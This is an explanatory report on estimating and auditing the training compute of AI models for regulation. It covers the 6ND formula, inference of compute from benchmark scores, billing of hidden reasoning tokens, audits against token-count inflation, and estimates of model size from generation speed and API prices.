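# Reasoning tokens, latency and price per task as evidence about claimed training compute

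## What a training compute claim says, and why a benchmark score is weak evidence about it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes so many operations that researchers write the totals as powers of ten and compare them by order of magnitude, or factors of ten. Some developers publish the totals for their models, and outsiders estimate the totals for others.

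Regulators and researchers use total training compute as a proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house research service, supports this use on the grounds that training compute has tracked capability, can be estimated before training starts, rises with the money spent, and can in principle be confirmed by a third party, such as a cloud company, without access to anything proprietary. Most outsiders can observe only the finished model's answers, response speed and price. For some years the answers alone allowed a rough check, because models trained with more compute scored higher on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. That check has become much weaker since developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer.

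### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model processes during training, counting repeats. The 6 comes from two steps. To process one token the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, so 4 more.

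The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a worked example in which training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The same formula can be used to work out the number of training tokens from the compute and parameter count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens for its 405 billion parameters.

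The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, so N is the total number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of parameters active per token. For example, a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens has a training compute of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total instead would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twenty times too high.

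A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved (the utilisation). The Commission does this for a language model whose documentation gives 370,000 hours of use on Nvidia's H100 chips. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The utilisation is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it, so at 35% it would be 30% lower.

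### What the total includes

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Later that month the Commission's AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Incorrect or misleading answers to such requests can bring fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests Mondaq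 describes concerned safety, security and copyright rather than compute, but a company with a model near the threshold now has good reason to care which side its compute total falls on.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommended that a compute threshold cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI has already identified 33 models that it believes reached that level, in a list that ends around mid-2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

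Two honest people could still report different totals for the same model, because training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They may also generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. A published figure may cover all of this or pretraining alone. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its Grok 4 model. If so, a pretraining figure for Grok 4 would be roughly half the true total.

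For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The annex on compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but it requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, which reinforcement learning does. The compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning probably also counts under the general rule, although the Commission does not say so explicitly.

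Providers may leave out the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, generating publicly available synthetic data, and training auxiliary models, such as those that grade outputs in reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This last exclusion matters a great deal when checking a claim from outside, because a small model with a very capable parent can score far better than its training compute would suggest, even if the reported total is correct.

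The Commission also allows an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. No outside method is nearly precise enough to detect a difference of that size.

### How Epoch AI inferred compute from scores

When a developer publishes neither the parameters and tokens nor the hardware, Epoch AI has in some cases worked backwards from benchmark results. The method starts with a set of models whose training compute is known and collects their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each benchmark Epoch AI then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to score against training compute. In its simplest form the curve is

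s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, x is the logarithm of training compute to base ten, m is the point at which the score reaches one half and k sets the steepness. A model with undisclosed compute has a score on the same benchmark, so one can solve for x. Epoch AI repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a result and takes the median of the answers.

Developers also learn to get more capability out of the same compute over time, so a curve fitted to old models would overstate the compute of new ones. Epoch AI dealt with this by keeping only reference models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google had released the model later than the others and the result would probably be too high.

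Epoch AI tested the method by removing models of known compute from the reference set one at a time and estimating each one's compute as if it were undisclosed. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
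| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

Qwen-2.5 72B is the awkward case for a regulator because its true training compute is below 10^25 but its estimate is above. More generally, a developer's stated figure would have to be wrong by something like a factor of five before this method could contradict it with much confidence. The method is therefore useful for checking wild claims, but not for catching a company that has rounded down to stay under a threshold.

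The curve also flattens near the top, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the formula above, a difference of one percentage point at a score of 95% changes the compute estimate about five times as much as one at 50%. Benchmarks on which the best models score near the maximum are therefore poor tools for estimating training compute.

Using benchmark scores to check a compute figure can also be circular. Epoch AI derived its training compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores, so those same scores can't confirm the figures.

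### Reasoning models and effort settings

Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. It lists o1, its successor o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10^25 FLOP but gives no number for any of them. It includes them because of the earlier models they were likely built on and the hardware their developers owned.

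A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. A model that starts its answer immediately can therefore do very little computation before answering. A reasoning model does more by first writing out intermediate steps, in which it tries an approach, checks the result and perhaps starts again. Developers use reinforcement learning to make it good at this. Writing more tokens uses more inference compute (the operations a trained model uses to answer a question), and on many tasks it improves the answer. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts, which Ord reproduces. They show accuracy on a difficult mathematics benchmark rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, with the compute used to answer each question, without further training.

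Providers often let customers choose how far to go along that second chart through an effort setting, with options such as low, medium and high. Changing the setting changes the score but not the weights. OpenAI's o3, first shown at the end of 2024, is an old but clear example. Its scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, ranged from 76% to 88% depending on how much compute it used, according to a chart in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper.

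Suppose that scores on some benchmark climb from 25% to 75% as training compute rises tenfold. On a sigmoid with that slope, the step from 76% to 88% would look like a 2.4-fold increase in training compute, even though training had not changed. This error is as large as the average error of Epoch AI's method, and adds to it. The distortion could be far larger. Ord reads the research as showing that ten times the inference compute can be worth as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

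Taking the median over many benchmarks does not remove the problem, because extra reasoning mostly raises scores. Ord expects the largest gains where a solution is objectively verifiable, as in some mathematics and programming, and smaller gains on tasks that people do by intuition. An estimate of a reasoning model's training compute would therefore depend on which benchmarks were included and on the effort setting used for each score.

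The obvious repair is to find out how much inference compute went into a score before comparing it with anything. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, the first of the two steps behind the 6 in 6ND, so

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens.

The invented model from earlier, with 50 billion active parameters, uses about 10^14 FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^15 on one of 20,000. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases, so if the longer answers score better, the difference comes entirely from inference. An outsider could instead compare the model's score at 10^14 FLOP per answer with the scores of other models at the same level, some of which have known training compute. The remaining difference might be informative about training, but models also differ in how much they gain from each token, and reinforcement learning can change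 that without changing the training total much.

For closed models, outsiders often have neither number this calculation needs. Providers tend to withhold the reasoning text or only summarize it, and many do not publish parameter counts. But they still have to charge for the tokens, deliver the answer at some speed and set a price.

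## Billed reasoning tokens: what is counted and who can check it

When software queries a closed model through an application programming interface (API), each answer comes with a usage record, a short list of token counts that the provider uses to calculate the charge. For a model with a hidden trace (reasoning text that the provider withholds or shows only in summary), this record is the most direct evidence outsiders have of how much inference compute went into an answer. However, the provider reports the count itself, and the customer never receives the reasoning text being counted.

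### Reading a usage record

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, contains this example:

| Field | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Input | 75 |
| Cached input (part of input) | 0 |
| Output | 1,186 |
| Reasoning (part of output) | 1,024 |
| Total | 1,261 |

The input is everything sent to the model, including the question, any instructions or documents, and earlier turns of the conversation. Cached input is the part the provider processed recently and can reuse from storage. It costs less and takes much less computation because the model does not process those tokens again. The output is everything the model generates. Here 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 for the answer, and OpenAI charges the output rate for all 1,186. If a customer sets a low output limit, the reasoning can use up the whole limit, and the customer then pays for the reasoning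 but gets no answer.

The 162 only approximates the length of the visible answer, because OpenAI also counts formatting tokens that the customer does not see. In a forum thread called *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a developer posted a record in which the reply "Hello, world!" used 214 output tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which leaves 22 for a two-word greeting. The discrepancy hardly matters in an answer of several thousand tokens, but it would distort a test of very short answers.

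Leaving out the hidden tokens is a much bigger mistake. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters would use about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP to generate OpenAI's 1,186 output tokens. Counting only the 162 visible tokens would give 1.6 × 10^13, about seven times too low. The gap is often wider. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token on four OpenAI models of the time, so the visible text was at most about 4% of the output tokens customers paid for.

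Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives a similar example with 348 output tokens, of which 312 are "thinking" tokens, Anthropic's name for reasoning tokens. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, while Anthropic lists them separately. One of Anthropic's examples has 1,062 input tokens and another 3,546 read from the cache, for a total of 4,608. Someone who compared the two companies' input fields directly would miss the cached tokens, which are most of the input in this example.

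Google counts reasoning tokens separately from output tokens. LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, documentation for a programming library that connects to Google's Gemini models, gives Gemini's total token count as the sum of input, output, thoughts and tool-use prompts. Google still charges for the thoughts. A reply in the forum thread *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?* quotes Google's documentation as pricing a response on output and thinking tokens together.

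| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output count | Includes reasoning | Includes reasoning | Excludes reasoning |
| Cached input | Inside the input count | Outside the input count | Inside the input count |
| Charge for reasoning | As output | As output | As output |
| Reasoning text | Summary on request | Summary, off by default on newer models | Summary on request, sometimes empty |

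The usage record a customer receives may also omit the reasoning count. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer showed a Gemini record with 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning tokens, but no field identified them. Another developer reported in *Batch Prediction* that one Gemini model left out the thinking count for bulk requests, although the responses showed signs of thinking. A third, in *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, reported a bill about 50 times higher than expected and blamed an outdated software library that did not report thinking tokens. These are individual complaints, and Google may have fixed the faults since, but anyone collecting counts from several sources should check that the fields add up to the total.

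### What the summaries leave out

OpenAI does not return its models' raw reasoning, and it sends a summary only to customers who ask for one. Anthropic's *Thinking* is more explicit about how the summary relates to the bill. A different model writes the summary, and customers pay for the full reasoning trace but not for the summary. Anthropic warns that the billed token count will not match the text in the response. On its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends no reasoning text by default, which shortens the wait for the answer but does not change the bill.

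The length of a reasoning trace cannot be inferred from the length of its summary. For example, some Anthropic models write short notes, called progress updates, between uses of a tool. The customer normally sees a sentence or two, but the output token count includes the full note. Google likewise applies its limits on thinking to the raw thoughts, not the summaries.

Providers send the full reasoning in encrypted form so that the customer's software can pass it back and the model can continue from where it stopped. According to *Gemini 생각*, a Korean edition of Google's guide, Google does this even when there was very little reasoning, and the accompanying summary may be empty. Customers cannot read the encrypted text, so they cannot use it to count reasoning tokens. They also cannot rely on asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic may refuse such requests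 on several recent models.

Keeping the full reasoning traces secret has a commercial purpose, because a competitor could use them for distillation. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing reasoning as safeguards against this. The secrecy also prevents customers from verifying the number of reasoning tokens they are billed for.

### Why equal counts can mean different amounts of work

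Suppose two providers each report 20,000 reasoning tokens, and both are telling the truth. The models may still have done quite different things.

Models use different tokenizers, the fixed procedures that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, the second model would appear to reason 30% longer even if both wrote the same words. An outsider can estimate the difference by sending a long text to both models and comparing the input counts. However, the ratio varies between English prose, code and mathematics, and nobody outside can see which of these a hidden trace contains. The correction matters for comparing how much models write, but not for estimating inference compute, because the formula uses the number of passes through the model, and each token takes one pass however much text it covers.

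A single count may also cover several attempts at the same question. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work before answering, and OpenAI bills the combined tokens at the model's ordinary rate. A total of 20,000 tokens could therefore be one long chain of reasoning or four chains of 5,000. Both would use roughly the same compute, but the wait and the likely effect on the score would differ. OpenAI's older pro models still have their own prices. Sun and colleagues listed o1-pro at $600 per million tokens and the ordinary o1 at $60. Part of that premium may have paid for attempts that the token count left out, in which case the count would understate the compute.

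Tool use can cause the same reasoning tokens to be counted several times. A model working on a long task may search the web or run code dozens of times, and each time the software sends a new request containing the conversation so far. Suppose the model generates 10,000 reasoning tokens at the start and the provider keeps them in the conversation for five more requests. They are counted once as output and five times as input, for a total of 60,000 tokens. Most of the repeats probably came from the cache and took little computation. Providers and models also differ in what they keep. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models retain reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older models drop it, so the same conversation can produce different totals. Output tokens are the safer figure for comparing reasoning, with input tokens listed separately.

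Some services run several models for a single request, and the models send messages to one another. Sun and colleagues point out that these messages can use a lot of tokens and that the customer usually sees none of them.

The answer may not come from the model the customer asked for. Anthropic screens requests to its most capable models for dangerous uses, such as writing malware, and a customer can arrange for another model to answer when the screening blocks a request. Anthropic says its chat app does this by default for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets evaluators name up to three such fallback models. A benchmark run with this option can therefore produce one score and one average token count for a mixture of two models. If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the tokens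 already sent at the rate of the model that produced them. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, a set of unofficial notes, describes a field in the usage record that lists each attempt separately. An evaluator could separate the two models' results only by saving that field as well as the totals.

### Proposals for auditing the count

A customer can do a little checking with the usage records alone. On recent Claude models, thinking from earlier turns stays in the conversation, and Anthropic charges for it again as input. Each answer should therefore reappear, at its full length, in the next request's input. Anthropic's example of a three-request conversation bears this out:

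| Request | Input, excluding cache | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1,033 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 1,630 |
| 3 | 2,706 | 1,468 |

The input grew by 1,047 tokens between the first and second requests and by 1,644 between the second and third. Each increase equals the previous output plus 14 tokens, which is a reasonable size for the customer's new question, since it was about equally short both times. The counts agree, but they all come from Anthropic, so their agreement cannot show that any of them is right.

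*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to a reasoning trace before anyone asks to inspect it. The provider makes a fingerprint of each reasoning token by combining numerical representations of the token and of the block of text around it. It then runs each fingerprint through a hash function, which converts data into a short code that changes if the data changes at all. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code is left. The provider sends this code, the root of the "hash tree", to an independent auditor.

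If the customer later suspects overbilling, the auditor asks for the fingerprints of some randomly chosen tokens and the other codes needed to compute the root from each one. A trace of 20,000 tokens needs a tree with 2^15 = 32,768 places, so each check takes only 15 extra codes. If the auditor computes a different root, the provider has changed something since making the commitment. A provider could also pad the trace with filler before building the tree, so CoIn uses two small neural networks to judge whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

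CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts while showing the auditor less than 40% of the numerical representations and less than 4% of the tokens. Modest inflation was harder to catch. When 10% of the tokens were forged, the detection rate was 40.1%. Sun and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is public, and added the false tokens themselves, so these rates come from simulated fraud, not any company's bills. To use CoIn on a commercial model, the provider would have to process every trace with the auditor's software, build the trees and answer the auditor's requests.

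PALACE, an auditing model, requires less of the provider. It predicts the length of the hidden trace from the customer's question and the visible answer. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, trained it with separate adjustments for mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions, because typical trace lengths differ so much between subjects. The provider takes no part in individual audits, but it must first release sample questions with complete traces and answers, and someone must verify that the provider's model produced them.

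Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 33% of the true length. For a real API response with 2,624 reasoning tokens, any prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 would count as correct. In one test, PALACE met this standard 63.8% of the time, and the methods they compared it with stayed below 50%. An auditor can add up predictions over many requests, so some of the errors cancel out.

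An error of a third is serious on a large bill, but it would be minor in a training compute estimate, since Epoch AI's method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With samples from an honest provider, PALACE could therefore be accurate enough for such estimates, despite its weakness as a billing check.

Both schemes depend on material that the provider supplies. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in the most permissive setting they tested, a dishonest provider could inflate its hidden reasoning counts by 1,469% on average, to nearly sixteen times the true figure, without detection. Passing one of these audits is therefore weak evidence that a count is correct. Inflation would bring the provider extra revenue, and it might also make the model's scores seem achievable with less training compute, because the model would appear to reason at great length.

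A stronger check would count the tokens as the model generates them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun et al.) discusses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can certify which program they ran. A certified program could do the counting and sign the result. Customers could then trust the number without seeing the trace, but only if providers agreed to run their models this way.

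### Checking the count against the clock

The customer can measure the wait for an answer without any help from the provider. Because a model writes one token at a time, the wait puts a limit on the length of a single chain of reasoning:

T ≤ s × (t − t₀)

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, s is the generation speed in tokens per second, t is the wait before the visible answer begins, and t₀ is the part of that wait taken up by queueing, the network and reading the input.

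In a 40-second wait at 80 tokens a second, with a negligible t₀, the model could have generated at most about 3,200 tokens in sequence. If the usage record gives 20,000, the model may have worked on at least seven chains in parallel at that speed, or the provider may generate hidden text faster than visible text, which would take 500 tokens a second for a single chain. Otherwise, the count is false.

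The weak point in the calculation is the speed, because the customer can time only the visible answer and the hidden reasoning may well run faster. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This works best on predictable text, and a reasoning trace full of routine algebra might be more predictable than the answer that follows it. Settings also affect timing. Anthropic's API reference, *Messages*, includes a "fast" mode that generates more tokens per second, and Anthropic's answers start sooner when the customer turns off the reasoning summary. All such settings should stay the same across measurements.

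Timing several questions of varying difficulty gives a better estimate than timing one. Suppose an easy question takes 22 seconds and a harder one 42, and the provider reports 1,600 and 3,200 reasoning tokens. The extra 1,600 tokens took 20 seconds, so the hidden speed is 80 tokens a second and t₀ is 2 seconds. If visible text also arrives at about 80 tokens a second, the counts are consistent with a single chain. If the provider had doubled both counts, the same calculation would give 160 tokens a second, which is indistinguishable from faster hidden generation. The check can therefore catch a count sixteen times too high more easily than one twice too high. The speed is also a clue to how much computation each token takes.

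Response time also sets only an upper limit on how many tokens one chain could have produced. A long wait does not show that the model produced many, because the request may have sat in a queue or the model may have been waiting for a web search to finish. Understated counts are therefore much harder to detect this way than inflated ones.

### Recounting when the trace is open

Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, return their full reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, includes this text by default when a model outputs it and charges for it as output. A customer can run the model's published tokenizer over the text and compare the token count with the number billed. The counts may not match exactly, because different sequences of tokens can produce the same text, as Hoque and colleagues note, and the model may not have generated the sequence that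 the tokenizer produces.

If the developer has also released the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own hardware, count the tokens as it generates them, and look up its active parameters. That gives them everything they need for the inference compute formula without relying on a provider's record. They can then time the same model through a commercial API, estimate the number of tokens from the response time, and compare the estimate with the number in the trace. This shows them how large the error usually is before they try the method on a model whose reasoning they cannot see.

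## Speed and price per token as evidence of compute per token

A model with 500 billion active parameters does about ten times as much computation per token as one with 50 billion, so 20,000 reasoning tokens from each represent very different amounts of compute. An outsider therefore needs to know the compute per token to convert a token count into inference compute. Providers of closed models rarely publish compute per token, but anyone can measure how fast the tokens arrive and look up their price. Larger models tend to be slower and more expensive, but a provider can also change a model's speed or price without changing the model.

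### FLOP per token

The figure of 2 FLOP per active parameter for a forward pass (one token's trip through all the model's layers) leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with every earlier one in its context. In a standard design, attention adds roughly

4 × L × d × ℓ

In the formula for FLOP per token, L is the number of layers, d is the hidden dimension (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) and ℓ is the number of tokens in the context so far.

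Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Its parameters account for about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Attention adds about 5 × 10^9 with 10,000 tokens in the context, or a third as much, and equals the parameter compute at about 31,000 tokens. Larger models reach equality at longer contexts, because the parameters in a layer grow roughly with the square of the hidden dimension while attention compute grows only in proportion to it. For a 20,000-token reasoning trace from this model, leaving out attention would understate the compute by about a quarter. That error is small compared with the uncertainty from not knowing a model's parameter count.

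Looped models are a more serious problem for anyone counting tokens. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output, so its compute per token is roughly

2 × (N₁ + r × N₂)

where N₁ is the number of parameters it uses once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block and r is the number of loops. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a model that ran its block eight times had about 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width but needed about as much compute per token. *LoopMTP* (2026) compares models of equal size instead, and there three to nine loops took 2.49 to 7.05 times the FLOP of a single pass.

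*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) compares the compute per token of Ouro-2.6B, an open model that loops four times per token, with that of two ordinary models. Ouro needs 6.75 times the FLOP per token of Qwen3-1.7B, which has about two-thirds as many parameters, and 2.63 times that of Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Ouro. After further training, Ouro solved 26.7% of the problems on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, while Qwen3-4B solved 3.3% and Qwen3-1.7B solved none. Each model could write at most 3,072 tokens per answer, so a comparison by tokens would treat their budgets as equal, although Ouro had several times the compute.

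A customer could not tell from a usage record that a closed model loops, but might infer it from the model's speed, because the extra passes take time.

### Reading the weights

Customers can measure a model's time to first token and its generation speed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the first as the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output, and the second as the number of output tokens divided by the time the model takes to produce them after that wait. A model can process all the tokens of a long input in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so time to first token depends largely on how fast the chip calculates. The model then generates its output one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again. Fetching them often takes longer than the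 arithmetic, so generation speed often depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory.

With a reasoning model, the wait for the first visible token includes both reading the input and hidden reasoning. A customer can measure how long the model takes to read the input only if they can turn the reasoning off.

For a single request, memory sets a limit on the generation speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

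Suppose a provider runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters on one Nvidia H200 and stores each parameter in one byte. The chip has to read 70 billion bytes from its memory for each token, and it can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it can generate at most about 69 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units can do 989 trillion operations a second, enough for about 7,000 tokens, so they would be idle 99% of the time.

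An outsider can use the same formula to estimate the number of parameters from the speed. Suppose a closed model generates 60 tokens a second. On one H200, with one byte per parameter, it could read at most 80 billion parameters per token. If the provider has split the model across eight chips, which read different parts of it at the same time, the limit rises to 640 billion. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually reduces accuracy a little, doubles the limit again to 1.28 trillion. Communication between the chips would lower these figures in practice. The customer cannot see how many chips there are or how the provider stores the weights.

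Generation speed depends on the number of bytes the chip reads, which for a looped model is more than the number it stores. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) compared a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters to a dense one with 3.9 billion on a single H100. With three loops, the two models needed the same compute per token and generated text at about the same speed, however many requests the chip handled at once. An outsider who inferred the looped model's size from its speed would therefore get its parameter count wrong but its compute per token about right, which is the more important figure for estimating inference compute.

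### Batching and speculative decoding

To avoid leaving their chips idle 99% of the time, providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, so that each reading of the weights produces one token for every request. In the 70-billion-parameter example, about 100 requests could share each reading before arithmetic became the limit, ignoring the memory and bandwidth their contexts use.

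Batching has a large effect on the cost per token, even though the model and its FLOP per token stay the same. Suppose a server with eight H200s costs $24 an hour. If it serves one customer at 100 tokens a second, it generates 360,000 tokens an hour at a cost of $67 per million. If it serves 64 customers at 60 tokens a second each, the cost falls to about $1.70 per million. Each customer's speed drops by 40%, while the cost per token drops by 97%.

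The hardware determines how much a provider can save by generating tokens more slowly. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates, in a simplified model, that generating tokens at the highest possible speed costs only about three times as much as the cheapest possible service. This model ignores the limits of the network between chips, and including them makes the range of costs much wider. A provider may therefore choose slow, cheap service if its customers have little use for extra speed.

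Batching can also make the speed of a mixture-of-experts model depend more on its total number of parameters than on its active ones, although only the active ones count towards inference compute. The hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, stored at one byte each on eight H200s. For a single request, the chips read only the 50 billion active parameters for each token, which would allow up to 768 tokens a second. In a large batch, as in a busy service, different tokens use different experts, so the chips read nearly all of the model at every step and the limit falls to about 38 tokens a second for each request.

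Speculative decoding can push the speed above the single-request limit, because the full model checks several drafted tokens each time it reads its weights. Marchenko and colleagues used one pass of their looped model to draft text for the full four-pass version. The full model accepted 3.1 of every 4 drafted tokens on average, and generation ran up to 1.65 times as fast. Compute per token rises slightly, because the full model also processes the drafted tokens that it rejects. At the 1.65-fold speedup, an estimate of model size based on speed alone would be about 60% of the true size.

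With this speed-up, the limit for the closed model at 60 tokens a second rises from 1.28 trillion parameters to about 2.1 trillion. Depending on the setup, the same measured speed can therefore imply a limit anywhere from 80 billion to 2.1 trillion parameters. The model could also be far smaller than any of these limits if the provider preferred large batches. High speed is evidence against a very large model, but a regulator would mostly want to know whether a supposedly small model is really large, and low speed is only weak evidence of that.

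### The GPT-4o estimate

Speed and price together can narrow the range somewhat, at least for someone willing to make assumptions about the provider's costs. In December 2024, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used both to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. His article for Epoch AI compared it with two earlier OpenAI models:

| Model | Output speed (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens |
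|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |

Erdil assumed that the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. He used a model of serving costs, with an H200 priced at $3 an hour, to calculate how quickly and cheaply OpenAI could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. He found that OpenAI would need a much smaller model to comfortably generate more than 100 tokens a second at GPT-4o's price. He settled on about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, and said that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

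Erdil's guess for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied even more on assumptions about profit. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served the model at about 60 tokens a second. Erdil thought a very well-optimised service might break even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He guessed 400 billion parameters partly because he expected Anthropic to charge well above its costs. If Anthropic had sold at cost, the same speed and price would have allowed a model more than four times as large.

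Both figures are for total parameters. If GPT-4o was a mixture-of-experts model, its compute per token was lower than 200 billion parameters would suggest, but Erdil's estimate does not show how much lower.

### What a price includes

A provider that covers its costs can't spend more on computing a token than it charges for it. GPT-4o's customers paid $10 for a million tokens, enough to rent an H200 for 12,000 seconds at $3 an hour. If the chip ran at its full 989 trillion operations a second, that would allow about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, enough for 5.9 trillion active parameters. At 5% of full speed, the limit would be about 300 billion parameters, and if half of the price were also profit, it would be about 150 billion. The limit depends mainly on utilisation and profit margin, which outsiders do not know.

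Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti found in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* that, among models of known size, those with more parameters tended to have higher input prices. Li and colleagues plotted prices against size for large open models and found that models with similar numbers of active parameters could have quite different prices. Price is therefore useful for distinguishing a very small model from a very large one, but much less useful for detecting a twofold or threefold difference in size.

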